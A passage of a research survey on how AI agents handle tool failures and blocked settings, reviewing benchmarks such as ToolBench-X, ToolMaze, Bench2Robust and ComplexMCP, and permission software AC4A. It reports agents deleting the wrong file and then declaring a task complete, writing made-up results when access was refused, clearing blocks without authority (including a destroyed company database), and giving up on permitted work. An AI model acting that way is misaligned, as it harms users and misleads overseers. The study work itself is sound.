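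The study also includes a test of agents on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. The agent proposes possible actions, the world model predicts the screen that would follow each one, and a selector chooses among them. The information about hidden state goes only to the world model. Neither the agent nor the selector receives it directly:

| Agent | Alone | With a world model | With a world model that receives the hidden state |
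|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 58.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4% | 44.8% | 47.4% |

The hidden state added two or three completed tasks out of 116 in each run, and no run lost a task it had completed without that state. This small but consistent gain doesn't show how well either agent would have done if it had received the state directly. It is also weak evidence about blocked settings, because the method supplies hidden state only for files, the clipboard, ordered lists and timers.

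One of the rescued tasks asked the agent to delete `q2a8_banana.mp3`, but the agent deleted `q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3` by mistake. Without information about the hidden state, the world model predicted that a search would no longer show the requested file, and the agent later declared the task complete. With that information, the world model predicted that the requested file would still be there, and the agent then deleted it. That run counted as a success even though the agent had also deleted a file that the user wanted to keep.

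## Experiments that change what the agent is told about the failure

The permission test in RetryRealistic didn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B failed to identify why a file was unreadable, or identified the cause but couldn't fix it. Researchers can try to tell these two explanations apart by giving an agent information about the failure and checking whether it then succeeds.

These experiments test different abilities depending on what they tell the agent. Suppose an agent couldn't send a text message because cellular service is off. If it learns only that its attempt failed, it still has to find the cause. If it learns that cellular service is off, it still has to choose a repair. If it also learns that it should call `set_cellular_service_status` and then send the text again, it only has to follow instructions. An agent that succeeds only with these instructions needed more help than the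 diagnosis alone.

In 2026, three groups of researchers ran experiments that changed what the agent was told about a failure. In none of them was the fault a setting the agent could change, so the results apply only by analogy to settings that block a tool.

### A hint after a failed attempt

Tian and colleagues built ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks. Each task has one correct answer, such as the total calories in several meals or a discount code that works at several merchants. A language model wrote a set of Python tools for each task and then added a fault to them. The team kept a task only if some sequence of calls still led to the correct answer, so an agent that fails has missed a sequence that works.

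There are five kinds of fault. The scores below are averages over the 12 models that the team tested:

| Fault | What goes wrong | How the agent can recover | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right result arrives in an unexpected form, such as with a unit attached | Extract the value | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name | Work out what the new form means | 42% |
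| Execution failure | A valid call times out or crashes | Retry, or use another tool | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or contradictory evidence | Check the sources against one another | 32% |
| Invocation error | Part of a call gets lost or altered on its way to the tool | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 26% |

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45%. To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues took 200 of the tasks and ran five models under four conditions:

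| Condition | What the agent gets | Change from no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Faulty tools and ten rounds | |
| Extra rounds | After a failure, ten more rounds and a record of the failed attempt | +3.5 to 11.5 points |
| Hint | After a failure, a brief explanation of what is wrong with the tools | +25.5 to 35.5 points |
| Clean tools | The same tasks without faults | about +35 to 50 points |

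The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 Mini solved 97 of the 200 tasks without help. Extra rounds let it solve another 7, while hints let it solve another 71. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with hints.

The extra rounds are a useful control for the hints. An agent given only extra rounds learns that its first answer was wrong, which a real agent often wouldn't know, and it can review what it did and try again. This was enough for GPT-5.4 Mini in only 7 of 103 failed tasks, so the hints must have helped through their content.

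Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck, and that an agent can often recover once it knows which fault it faces. These conclusions follow only if the hints gave the agent a diagnosis and nothing more.

### What a hint can give away

The team publishes the prompts that produced and used the hints, but not the individual hints. The prompt for writing hints allows "diagnostic information about the observed failure to support recovery" and forbids revealing the final answer. These rules permit a wide range of hints. A hint could explain that a field has a new name, or it could give the new name.

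The prompt that agents use to fill in a tool's arguments suggests that some hints go further than diagnosing the failure. It has a slot for the tool's required inputs, which can come from the tool's documentation or from the hint. If part of a call is lost on the way to the tool, a list of required inputs gives the agent most of what it needs to repair the call. The prompt also includes an instruction to reuse verified values exactly "unless a hint explicitly requires normalization" (converting a value into a standard form).

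Another prompt, which governs the agent's choice of next action, mentions a label for the type of fault without a recovery procedure. Giving agents only this label would test diagnosis more cleanly, but none of the four conditions on the 200 tasks does this.

The same prompt also puts agents without hints at a disadvantage by allowing them at most one unguided retry for each failed tool. If a tool starts working only on the third call, an agent that follows this rule can't get it to work by retrying, however well it understands the fault. The rule presumably also applied during the extra rounds, since those agents had no hints. Some of the gap between the results with hints and those with extra rounds may therefore come from permission to retry.

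These problems weaken the conclusion but don't overturn it. Hints beat extra rounds by 24 to 32 points for all five models, and the retry rule should matter mostly for execution failures. The agents clearly lacked information they could have used, but it is less clear whether they needed to know the cause of the failure, the remedy or both.

For many faults in ToolBench-X, knowing what went wrong is nearly the same as knowing how to recover. An agent that knows a field has moved, for example, knows where to read the value. On ToolSandbox's simulated phone, an agent that learns that low battery mode is on still has to find the tool that turns it off, turn on cellular service and remember the unsent message. It also has to make a lasting change to the phone's settings, whereas an agent in ToolBench-X recovers by calling its tools differently or reading their results more carefully. Hints of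 the same quality could therefore help less in ToolSandbox. Its error messages already identify low battery mode, and agents in 2024 still failed some of its tasks.

### What agents do after the first error

Tian and colleagues also recorded what the agent did right after its first failed call. Depending on the model, it called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs and gave up immediately in fewer than 12%.

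How often a model retries is a poor guide to how well it recovers. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and GPT-4o both retried often, but Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite solved 51% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 36%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to switch tools instead and solved 41%. The team takes this as further evidence for its conclusion, because success seems to depend on whether the response suits the fault.

A high retry rate does not by itself show poor diagnosis, though that is a reasonable interpretation. Repeating the call is a sensible first response to a timeout. The agents were also told, "If a tool fails, retry it or use another available tool", so many of them were following instructions. Comparing the retry rates for timeouts and for changed field names would be more informative, because an agent that understood its errors would retry much more often after a timeout.

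The unsuccessful runs also differ in ways that a single bottleneck doesn't explain. GPT-4o kept making calls without recovering in 520 of its 709 failures, while Doubao stopped early or gave an invalid answer in 312 of its 539. The cutoffs between these categories are partly arbitrary, because the team set them at the median number of calls, but the contrast is too large to depend on the exact cutoff. In some of its failed runs, Doubao might have needed to keep trying more than it needed a better diagnosis.

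### A general warning that tools may fail

Only someone who already knows what a specific fault is can give the agent a hint about it. Zhu and colleagues tested help that a developer could give in advance. They warned the agent that its tools might fail and gave it general advice about what to do.

Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A typical task chains several tools together, for example by looking up a share price, converting it to euros and sending the result to someone. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults. The faults form a grid:

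| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The first call returns an error such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Every call returns an error such as "Tool Permanently Removed" |
| Silent | The first call returns wrong data without an error | Every call returns wrong data without an error |

The silent faults produce data that has the right format but makes no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. The agent should call the tool again when a fault is temporary and switch to another tool when it is permanent. In the quarter of tasks that have no alternative tool, the agent passes if it stops and reports the problem.

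The standard prompt instructs agents to complete every part of the task and to take every fact from a tool. The other prompt adds a warning that "Tools may occasionally fail or return unexpected data". It also advises agents to check that results are complete and plausible, notes that different combinations of tools may do the same job, and asks agents to stop and report if no available approach works. The warning doesn't identify the faulty tool or the type of fault.

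Success rates for two of the nine models were:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Open, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |
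| **Average** | **21.9%** | **42.0%** | **26.4%** | **46.3%** |

With working tools, Sonnet succeeded on 77.0% of the tasks. The warning brought it almost back to that level when the fault was open and temporary. The warning doesn't describe the particular error, so Sonnet must already have been able to recognize an error that a retry would clear, but it often didn't act on that ability under the standard prompt.

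This suggests a third explanation for failed recoveries, besides not finding the cause and not being able to act on it. An agent may be able to do both but not treat recovery as part of its job. Hwang and colleagues improved results on ToolSandbox by telling agents not to give up, which also fits this explanation.

The warning also helped a lot with silent faults, whereas general instructions had done little about the partial and plausible data in RetryRealistic and in Kraishan's experiments. This is probably because ToolMaze's wrong data looks implausible. An agent that checks for plausible values can catch a negative stock count, but the same check won't reveal that half of a sales table is missing. The warning also closely matches the benchmark's faults, which include the missing fields and unreasonable values that agents are told to look for.

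Some of the improvement with permanent faults may come from the agent being told how to pass, rather than from better recovery. On tasks without an alternative tool, the agent can pass only by stopping, but the standard prompt contains an instruction to complete everything. The warning adds permission to stop and a format for reporting an abandoned task.

Weaker models got less from the warning. MiniMax-M2.7 improved only from 19.0% to 21.9%, and almost all of that gain came from open faults. Gemini had the best average with the warning, 46.3%, but it scored 71.3% with working tools. Sonnet still failed about 60% of the tasks with open, permanent faults. The agent can read in the error message for these faults that the tool is gone, so it has little to diagnose. It has to find another way to complete the task and revise the rest of its plan, or recognize that there is no other way.

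### The same guidance in different places

An agent can respond differently to the same wording depending on where it appears. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open-weight models of 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

A model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. Errors normally arrive in a tool message. Woo and colleagues' first study used 60 scenarios with six tools that look up information, such as flight and parcel details. The agent was supposed to retry the call after a temporary error, correct the call if the error message identified a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if it couldn't fix the problem.

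The team presented each error in four forms. In two of them, the error stayed in the tool message. In the other two, the team deleted the failed call and its result, then described them in a note at the end of the user's message. One form in each pair added a sentence of guidance. For a temporary error, the guidance included "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

Two of the eight models in this study illustrate the results. The figures show how often the model took the right next action:

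| Model and error | Tool message | Tool message with guidance | User note | User note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong value | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, can't fix | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong value | 98% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, can't fix | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

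When the tool message included guidance, Qwen3-8B had both the diagnosis of a temporary error and the remedy, but it repeated the call in only 8% of cases. It always repeated the call when the same error appeared in a user note without guidance, so a lack of information can't explain its failure in the first condition.

But the note also made Qwen3-8B call the tool again in many cases where it should have stopped, so the perfect score with the note doesn't show that it had understood the error either. Moving the error seems to have made another call more likely, whether or not it made sense. Llama-3.1-8B is an extreme case. It tried again after almost every error, so a benchmark with only temporary faults would give it a nearly perfect score.

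Stronger wording didn't help. Llama stopped in none of 60 cases when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again", but it stopped in 59 of 60 when the team left the failed call in the conversation and put the note in a new user message after it.

A second study tested the new user message on all 13 models. On average, it worked at least as well as deleting the failed call, but most of its advantage came from the two Llama models, where the difference was large. The two arrangements were about equal overall for the other models. When the error stayed in the tool message, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of the errors it couldn't fix. The rate was 2% when the team deleted the failed call and 100% with a new user message.

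In the same study, the team inserted three kinds of error at each of 30 points in six real coding-agent sessions, making 90 cases. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took the right next action in about 21% of cases when it saw the ordinary error and in 55.6% when the guidance came in a new user message. Qwen3.6-27B improved from about 23% to 57.8%. Both models still did something else in more than 40% of cases, even though the guidance stated what to do. Some of those actions may have been sensible, since an agent often has several ways forward in a long coding session.

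### Better next steps, but not always better outcomes

In the first two studies, the researchers knew which call had failed and why. In the third, Woo and colleagues built their method into the software that runs the model. The software had to recognize an error from its text, classify it, and add the matching guidance in a new user message.

They tested it on 100 ToolMaze tasks that have no alternative tools, using the open faults only. The success rate rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the first 50 of those tasks, it rose by 10.5 points for models with 32 or 70 billion:

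| Models | Fault | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion parameters | Temporary | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| 7–8 billion parameters | Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | Temporary | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | Permanent | 51.0% | 62.0% |

Most of the smaller models' gain came from retrying after a temporary fault. When the fault was permanent, the agent passed by stopping, so those passes don't mean that it finished more work for the user.

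The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's open errors. It gave none for 66.3% and the wrong guidance for 3.9%, where it treated permanent errors as temporary. More accurate guidance would probably have helped more, since success was another 16.8 points higher for the smaller models and 18.5 points higher for the larger ones in a comparison run that based guidance on the true type of every fault. That guidance was in the tool message, where guidance had generally worked less well in the earlier studies, so its accuracy seems to have outweighed its poor placement.

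The method made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, the 24 tasks from Kraishan's experiments. Scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Guidance based on the true type of fault made no clear difference either, so inaccurate classification can't fully explain the result. Woo and colleagues suggest that one better step may not change the outcome, because Loud/Quiet scores the final state after a multi-turn conversation. One of the three open faults in Loud/Quiet is a missing tool, for which their software gives no guidance. The agents also had less room to improve, since they already scored about 80% and 77% on the open faults without help.

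Guidance changed the outcome in a small test where a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. In all 12 runs with guidance, the agent reported the problem and wrote no results. Without guidance, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of made-up results in 5. The guidance for this type of error includes an instruction to tell the user what happened, so the test shows that the agent followed the instruction, not that it decided on its own to stop.

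Woo and colleagues give the same warning about their own scores, which "measure response to that guidance, not unaided diagnosis". In each study, the software or the researchers had already diagnosed the failure. The studies still show something about how agents act on a diagnosis. If an agent is given the right answer and still does the wrong thing, a better diagnosis won't be enough.

This kind of guidance could even prevent a repair. The team's software classifies "permission denied" as a problem the agent can't fix and tells the agent to inform the user. That is often right, but an agent that followed this guidance in RetryRealistic would never have tried `chmod`.

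### What real error messages contain

Hints and guidance would matter less if ordinary error messages explained the problem. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of servers that offer tools to agents through Model Context Protocol. According to their summary, the audit found that the servers' machine-readable fields flag most failures but never give the cause or how to fix it.

The audit comes from Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, who wanted to know how much an ordinary program could learn from a failed call. He drew a random sample of 54 code repositories from a public registry of tool servers. Fifteen of them advertised a server that he could reach over the internet, and ten of those worked. He then caused 21 failures on purpose with harmless calls, and assessed what each response contained:

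| What the response reveals | Machine-readable fields alone | Fields and text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The general kind of response needed | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, argument or credential is at fault | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when it is safe to repeat the call | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the columns matters for agents. A conventional program could detect that 18 calls had failed but not why, because it can't reliably interpret a sentence written for people. A language model can read the sentence, and for 19 of the 21 failures it would find the cause there. The audit therefore doesn't show that servers leave agents without a diagnosis.

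The audit is also too narrow to show how well servers explain a blocked setting. Of the 21 failures, ten were calls to tools that didn't exist, seven had an argument of the wrong type, three had an invalid value and one was a missing login. Such mistakes are easy for a server to explain because the fault is in the request it has just received. A server may have much less information about why a file is locked or a connection is down. Mehan avoided timeouts, rate limits and half-finished actions so as not to disrupt anyone's service, and he did all the coding himself.

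He also found 12 places in the sampled repositories' code that build error messages. Seven produce plain text, and five put structured data inside the text. None uses a standard code for the cause or for the recommended action. An agent that moves between servers can't count on finding the cause in the same form, or at all.

### Naming the cause without naming the remedy

Mehan also ran a small test that separates the cause from the remedy more cleanly than ToolBench-X does. He showed the 21 failures to two small models, Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion. Each model had to choose a response from a list that included correcting the request, logging in, waiting, using another tool and stopping. It saw every failure five times under each of four conditions, making 105 choices per condition:

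| What the model saw | Llama 3.2: preferred response | Qwen 3.5: preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| The original response | 42 | 6 |
| The original response and a code for the cause | 39 | 5 |
| The same, with the recommended action as structured data | 95 | 39 |
| The same, with the recommended action as a sentence | 105 | 30 |

Telling the models the cause of the failure didn't help either of them, but telling them what action to take helped both a lot. This appears to contradict ToolBench-X's conclusion that agents can usually recover once they know what is wrong.

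The contradiction is weaker than it looks because the original responses already included the cause in 19 of 21 cases, so the code mostly repeated what the model could read. The test therefore provides little evidence about agents that don't know the cause. Llama 3.2 chose the preferred response only 40% of the time when the cause was nearly always available, but every time when a sentence named the action. This model had trouble using the cause to choose a suitable response, or perhaps guessing which response Mehan preferred. For instance, an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist could reasonably correct the name or look for another tool.

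The models also only had to choose a label. They didn't have to correct a request, log in or finish a task, so the test doesn't measure whether they can fix the failure.

Model size may explain much of the disagreement. The gap between DeepSeek-V4 and Llama-3.1-8B on unreadable files also supports this, since both models received an error that identified the problem. With the hints in ToolBench-X, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved most of the tasks. These results would all fit if capable models could usually work out a simple remedy from a clear statement of the cause, while small models often needed to be told the remedy too. For a chain of settings like the one on the simulated phone, even a capable model might need to be told more than the cause, because the remedy takes several steps in the right order.

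## Blocks that the agent cannot or may not remove

On ToolSandbox's simulated phone, an agent that gets a `PermissionError` should turn off low battery mode and carry on. Woo and colleagues use a permission denial as their example of an error that the agent can't fix, so in their study the agent should stop and tell the user. An agent that responded to every permission error in the same way would do well on one test and badly on the other.

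Both responses can be right, because a permission error alone isn't enough to determine what the agent should do next. The agent also needs to know why the setting has its current value and who has the authority to change it.

### A fault, a preference or a rule

Suppose a traveler asks an agent to look up a train, and the search fails because data roaming is off. The switch could be off for several reasons:

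| Why roaming is off | Who can decide | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fault: an update reset the switch | The traveler, who wants it on | Turn it on and search again |
| Preference: the traveler is avoiding charges | The traveler | Ask first, or suggest Wi-Fi |
| Rule: the employer that owns the phone forbids roaming | The employer | Leave it off, then suggest Wi-Fi or report the problem |

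The search tool could return the same error in all three cases. The employer's rule is realistic, since Apple's *Device management command settings options list* includes data roaming, Bluetooth and Personal Hotspot among the features an organization can allow or prevent on devices it manages. The traveler can't waive such a rule, so asking them for permission wouldn't help.

The agent can't turn on roaming if the employer has locked the switch, and trying only produces another error. If the employer forbids roaming in a written policy but leaves the switch working, the agent can turn on roaming but shouldn't.

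Blocks that an agent cannot remove and blocks that it may not remove need different tests. ToolSandbox's Insufficient Information tasks withhold a necessary tool to test whether an agent recognizes that it cannot do something. To test whether an agent respects a limit on what it may do, a benchmark has to supply the forbidden tool and check that the agent does not use it.

Preferences are harder to test because a request can imply consent. A traveler who says "get me online, whatever it costs" has agreed to roaming charges, while one who only asks about a train has not. ToolSandbox puts the consent in the simulated user's instructions, which the agent can't read.

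*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) prints seven grading notes for a ToolSandbox task in which the agent has to find the user's current city. The agent must turn off low battery mode, then turn on Wi-Fi and location service, look up the location and report the city. No note requires it to ask for the user's consent before changing anything. An agent that left low battery mode on out of caution would fail the first note and probably most of the others.

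### What the error text leaves out

Hwang and colleagues show a `PermissionError` that gives the cause of the failure but doesn't indicate whether the agent may turn off low battery mode. The error would be the same whether the owner had forgotten the mode was on or needed the battery to last until evening.

Error messages from real tool servers sometimes suggest a step that the agent may be unable to take. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines 3,001 messages from 150 popular Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Nearly all the messages include the cause of the failure, and 949 also include a next step. Half of those steps are correct only under conditions that the server can't observe, such as which tools, login or permissions the caller has.

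The problem is worse for errors involving credentials, permissions and rate limits. Of the 128 next steps for these errors, 99 depend on the caller. Of those, 93 require something a developer could do but an agent with only the protocol's tools could not, such as changing a configuration or running a command in a terminal.

An agent that took such a message literally would usually be right to report that it was stuck. In 12 of the credential cases, however, the server itself offered a tool that could make the repair, so the agent could remove a block that looked permanent. Conversely, a block can look removable when the agent has a tool that would clear the error but no authority to use it.

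The agent therefore has to look beyond the error. Mehan excluded the caller's login state and the policies of the software running the agent from his audit of failed calls, because a program can't learn them from the failed result alone. An agent might find them in its instructions or in the user's earlier messages. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, for example, the manual lists problems that the agent must hand over to a human. If the agent finds nothing in either place, it can ask.

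### Deciding in advance what can work

Chen and colleagues, at Amazon, built Bench2Robust to add failing tools to existing benchmarks. Before each run, they fix which kind of response could succeed:

| Scenario | What happens to the tools | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Original path works | Calls fail at random, but no necessary tool stays out of service | Retry |
| Switch needed | One tool stays out of service, but another can do the same job | Use the other tool |
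| No path works | Every route to completing the task stays blocked | Stop and hand the problem over |

In all three scenarios, a call to an unblocked tool has a 40% chance of a random fault, with at most five faults per run and at most two in a row on the same tool. A third failure in a row therefore means that the tool is blocked, although the agent isn't told this. The limits also prevent random faults from making a solvable task impossible.

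Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, first with working tools and then with failing ones. In 69 of the 70 combinations, the model did worse with failing tools, by between 1.8 and 46.7 percentage points. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which gained six points on a set of 50 airline tasks, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance.

The telecom tasks from τ²-bench show how much a good score can depend on working tools. The last column converts the published percentages into tasks:

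| Model | Working tools | Failing tools | Net tasks lost, out of 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 71.1% | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 89.5% | 68.4% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.6% | 29.8% | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.1% | 19.3% | 2 |

Qwen3-4B solved only about 24 tasks when the tools worked, so its score had little room to fall, and its small drop is not a sign of robustness. MiniMax and GLM solved nearly all the tasks in the ordinary version, and each lost more than a fifth of its successes.

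The faults were much more frequent than most real services would produce, and Chen and colleagues describe the setting as a severe stress test. On a set of retail tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 21.6% when 40% of calls had faults and 53.2% when 5% did. Scores also fell for several reasons. Three of the nine kinds of random fault return missing, outdated or wrong data without an error, so an agent could fail without facing an obvious choice between retrying and switching.

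Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a list of substitute tools, estimates of how often runs had recovered from each error, and rules for recovery, such as transferring the customer to a human only after trying retries and alternatives. With this information, the model's score on retail tasks with failing tools rose from 20.1% to 36.9%. Training on failures raised it to 40.8%.

Bench2Robust adds a third answer to the conflict over permission errors, which is that repeating the call may clear them. One of its faults is an HTTP 401 or 403 response, which normally means that the caller hasn't logged in or isn't allowed access, but in this benchmark it occurs at random. In runs with this fault, training and extra information together raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 13.5% to 36.1%. If part of that gain came from learning to repeat refused requests, that part wouldn't carry over to services that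 refuse requests on purpose.

### Why the hopeless cases went unscored

The published scores don't cover cases where the agent has no way to complete the task. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues built on give credit for completing a task, such as canceling an order. If the agent can't complete the task, it fails, even if it recognizes the problem promptly and explains it clearly.

Chen and colleagues gave agents no separate credit for stopping correctly during training because they worried that it would teach them to stop too soon. Their training reward is up to 1 for a completed task and up to 0.3 for an incomplete one, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took.

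Chen and colleagues included hopeless runs in the later stages of training, first as 10% of the mix and then as 25%. The agent's handover rate rose from 23.7% before these runs to 33.3% in the later stages. This could mean that the agent got better at recognizing hopeless cases, or that it gave up more often in general. Chen and colleagues don't claim that it learned when to stop.

A score of zero is hard to interpret when a benchmark gives no credit for stopping. In *ToolMisuseBench*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested three scripted agents, which follow fixed rules rather than use a language model. The 1,000 test tasks involve records, searches, files and schedules. Each agent solved about half the tasks whose fault was a timeout or a changed tool format, but none whose fault was an authorization failure or a rate limit.

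To succeed, an agent has to meet every criterion for the task. The criteria can cover the final state and the number of successful calls, but Sigdel and Baral don't describe any that give credit for reporting a lack of authorization. If no permitted action can clear an authorization failure, even a perfect agent would score zero.

Sigdel and Baral suggest that stronger agents will need to switch goals or choose safer fallback actions. Doing so would raise an agent's score only if the tasks allow it and the scoring criteria accept it. Their benchmark counts policy violations separately from success, which could help distinguish an agent that respected a denial from one that broke a rule while failing.

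### What a test made only of removable blocks rewards

An agent that removes every block it meets would score 100% on a benchmark of 100 removable blocks. If the benchmark instead had 50 removable blocks and 50 that the agent should leave alone, the same agent would score 50%. Only the second benchmark tests whether the agent leaves blocks alone when it should.

More generally, let *p* be the share of blocks that are removable, *r* the share of those that the agent removes, and *s* the share of standing blocks that it handles correctly. Its score is

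$$\text{score} = p\,r + (1-p)\,s$$

Three imaginary agents show what follows:

| Agent | Removable blocks cleared (*r*) | Standing blocks handled correctly (*s*) | Score if all are removable | Score if half are standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always removes the block | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always stops and reports | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Usually tells them apart | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

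The first test ranks the agent that always removes blocks above the one that can usually tell which blocks are removable. That ranking would hold on any test where more than 80% of the blocks are removable, so adding a few non-removable blocks wouldn't reverse it.

Overall scores don't distinguish the first two agents even on the balanced test, which is a good reason to report *r* and *s* separately. An overall score also gives the two mistakes equal weight, although an unnecessary question might take a minute of the user's time, while an unauthorized repair can destroy a company's database, as one did at PocketOS.

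Test designers could build such cases in pairs that share the same request, tools and first error. In one version, the owner would have said earlier that low battery mode must stay on. An agent that always turns the mode off would fail that version, and an agent that always stops at the first error would fail the other. This would also address the worry about rewarding early stopping, at least in a test, because an agent that always stops would get only half the credit.

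The pair works only if the agent can find the fact that distinguishes the two versions. If the owner's wish exists only in the scoring file, the agent has to guess. When nothing available to the agent shows what the owner wants, the test should accept asking the owner as a correct next step.

### Agents that give up too early

A benchmark can also have too many blocks that the agent cannot or may not remove, because agents also fail by stopping when they could continue. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 tasks in simulated apps for messaging, shopping, flights, stocks and other services. The agent had more than 300 tools, and a run passed only if it made all the required changes and no others.

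In one task, the user wants to like a friend's latest post. GPT-5.1 finds the post and tries to like it, but gets a network error with the advice "please try again". It reports the problem and stops without trying again, although one of its tools speeds up the app's network connection. In the reference solution, the agent calls that tool, tries again and succeeds.

Li and colleagues call this pattern "strategic defeatism", a tendency to explain a failure instead of trying to recover from it. They found it especially prominent in GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded. The model's averages fit the description:

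| | Tasks solved | Valid tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 10.2 |
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 10.1 |

A model may also make few calls because it misunderstood a task or thought it had finished, so the averages don't measure how often it gave up. Across models, Li and colleagues found fewer failures from giving up than from assuming a clean starting state, such as an empty shopping cart, without checking.

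GPT-5.1 stopped early and did less work, but by a rough measure it wasn't more careful with the work it did. It made the fewest unintended changes of any model, about 1.4 for every 100 changes that the tasks required, compared with 4.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. But it also made only about 25 of every 100 required changes, while Gemini made 86. GPT-5.1 therefore made roughly one unintended change for every 17 correct ones, and Gemini made one for every 20.

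Chen and colleagues describe two similar failures by Qwen3-4B before training. In one, the agent had finished two of a customer's three requests when a lookup returned an error about a missing field. It transferred the customer to a human without retrying, leaving the third request, to cancel an order, undone. In the other, its first attempt to identify the customer by name and zip code returned garbled data. It immediately transferred the customer to a human, although it could have looked the customer up by email address.

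These agents had permitted options left, so more persistence would have been an improvement. It is less clear whether an agent should persist at other steps in ComplexMCP. In Li and colleagues' diagram of the messaging app, sending a message may require unblocking the contact. A user who asks to message someone they have blocked might be happy to unblock them, or might have forgotten about the block. Unblocking would also let that person message the user and see the user's posts again, which the user didn't ask for.

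An agent could reasonably ask before doing that. But Li and colleagues score the final state of the apps, so a run that ended with the question would fail, as did the run in which GPT-5.1 stopped because of the network error.

The stock-trading app separates more clearly what the agent may do from what the user must do. When an agent tries to sell shares, it can get an error that the trading password must be entered first. The agent then calls a tool that waits for the user to type the password, and afterwards it repeats the order. In the runs that Li and colleagues print, the user always enters the correct password, so those runs don't show what an agent would do if the user declined.

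### Asking, or suggesting a permitted route

An agent that is denied access has options besides breaking the rule or abandoning the task. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes software that controls what an agent may do in apps and on web pages. The paper treats denials as a normal part of an agent's work, since the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options.

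A permission in AC4A combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for January. Before a call runs, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts the ones the user has granted. If any remain, it blocks the call. For example, an agent with access to January that requests events from January 1 to February 15 still needs permission for February. A dashboard shows the user which permissions are missing.

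What the agent does next depends on a mode set in its prompt:

- In Ask mode, the agent requests the missing permission and, where possible, identifies the exact access that the software denied.
- In Skip mode, it suggests a way to do the task without the restricted resource, or asks the user how to proceed.
- In Infer mode, a language model drafts the missing permission, and the agent waits for the user to approve it.

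A fourth mode grants permissions automatically. Sharma and Grossman call it insecure and recommend it only for experiments or for cases where a record of what happened is enough.

A phone's owner could let an agent change cellular service but not low battery mode. If both settings blocked the agent from sending a text, in Ask mode it would request permission to turn off low battery mode and explain why. In Skip mode, it might offer to send an email instead if Wi-Fi was already on. Either response respects the owner's decision and gives the owner a chance to get the message out.

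The software also protects the phone when an agent wrongly assumes it may turn off low battery mode, because the call fails and the phone stays as it was. But the software can't enforce a restriction that the owner forgot to set. The user also isn't always the right person to ask for permission. Sharma and Grossman note that in a company, supervisors or the legal department might grant it instead.

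The AC4A paper demonstrates its software on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. In the game, the agent can't see past games until the user grants permission to read them, and it needs a separate permission to delete one. The demonstrations show that AC4A can enforce such limits, but two cases are too few to establish how reliably an agent will ask a useful question or find a permitted alternative.

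A benchmark could test whether an agent asks permission before changing a setting by varying the owner's answer. If ToolSandbox's simulated user sometimes refused, for example, an agent would have to ask first and change the setting only if the user agreed. An agent that never asked would still pass whenever the user would have agreed, so the test would also need to check that the agent asked before making the change.

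## SecondChance: whether a repair is complete, lasts and is reported

An agent can also get a setting wrong itself. Suppose a customer abroad has two phone lines and wants data roaming on the first, but the agent turns it on for the second. The tool returns a success message because it did what the call specified. The first line still has no data, the second could run up charges, and the agent sees no error for either problem.

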